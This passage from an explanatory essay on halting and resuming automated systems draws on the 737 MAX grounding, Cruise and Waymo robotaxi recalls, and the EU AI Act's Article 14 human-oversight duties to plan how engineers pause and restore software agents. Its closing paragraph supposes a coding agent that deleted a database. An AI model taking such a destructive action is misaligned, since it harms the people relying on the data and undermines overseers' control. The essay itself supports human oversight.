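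The grounding applied to every 737 MAX but not to older 737s, which lacked the suspect system. Returning the MAX to service took much longer than deciding to ground it. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that investigators linked to the crashes. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight-control computers at once. The FAA tested how the software behaved when parts failed, audited the code and flew the aircraft. Crews from four airlines took part in the tests, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new training. A panel of experts who had played no part in the original approval also reviewed the changes.

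The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Levin (2020) reported in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* that the 20-month grounding was the longest of any jetliner in American history. Airlines still had to complete the repairs and any required training before an aircraft could carry passengers, and the FAA inspected each newly built aircraft individually. In 2024, after grounding one version, the 737-9, the FAA added an audit of the production line and closer monitoring of problems in service. Software agents would seldom justify 20 months of work, but the engineers could follow the FAA's example by having people who didn't build a fix help to judge it, and by requiring each agent to meet the conditions before it returns.

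### Stopping a robotaxi fleet, or only part of its driving

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its whole driverless service after one crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then paused driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

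Restricting all of Cruise's cars was reasonable because they ran the same software, so any of them might have tried to pull over in the same situation. The accusation about safety information made a narrower pause harder to defend, since a regulator that doubts a company's account of one crash can't easily trust its predictions about the other cars. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before driverless passenger service had resumed.

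Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has mostly restricted particular kinds of driving. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted driving only at times and places where fast roads might flood and the failure could recur. The restriction applied to all 3,791 driverless cars while Waymo worked on a permanent fix, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall notice from America's road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

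Waymo did not restrict its service after its cars illegally passed school buses. The cars would stop for a bus but sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. They asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). All 3,067 affected cars had the update by 17 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), but this doesn't show how well the fix worked.

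In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in six separate events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. At the end of July, it announced that freeway service would return, starting in Phoenix, with other cities to follow (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

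The fault came back, and Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, but it kept driving on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

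Stopping everything in May wouldn't have made Waymo's June software any better. The weak point was the decision to resume service. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures takes about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Miles driven on open roads don't count towards that total. Waymo's recall notice describes what the new software does but gives no such count. Restoring service city by city limits how many places the fault can recur in, but it helps detect the fault only if cars in the first city encounter enough closures.

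California's restriction has a condition but no end date. That makes sense for a regulator, which depends on the company to produce a fix. The engineers control both the restriction and the repair, so they also need an end date to make sure somebody is working on the repair.

### What the EU's Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or lending. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

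- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions include some police and border work.

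These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU fast-tracked an amendment delaying them, which came into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

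Article 14 requires that overseers be aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses this term for overtrust in AI outputs. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to be aware that they may also reject good work after seeing a failure. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments concluded that instructions can't prevent automation bias. A company would learn more about whether its overseers are effective from planted commands than from a record of who attended the training.

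Article 14 also covers oversight one system at a time. An overseer with a working stop button can halt the agent that deleted the database, but the Article doesn't set out how to decide which of the other 39 agents to stop. Companies will have to write that part of the plan themselves.
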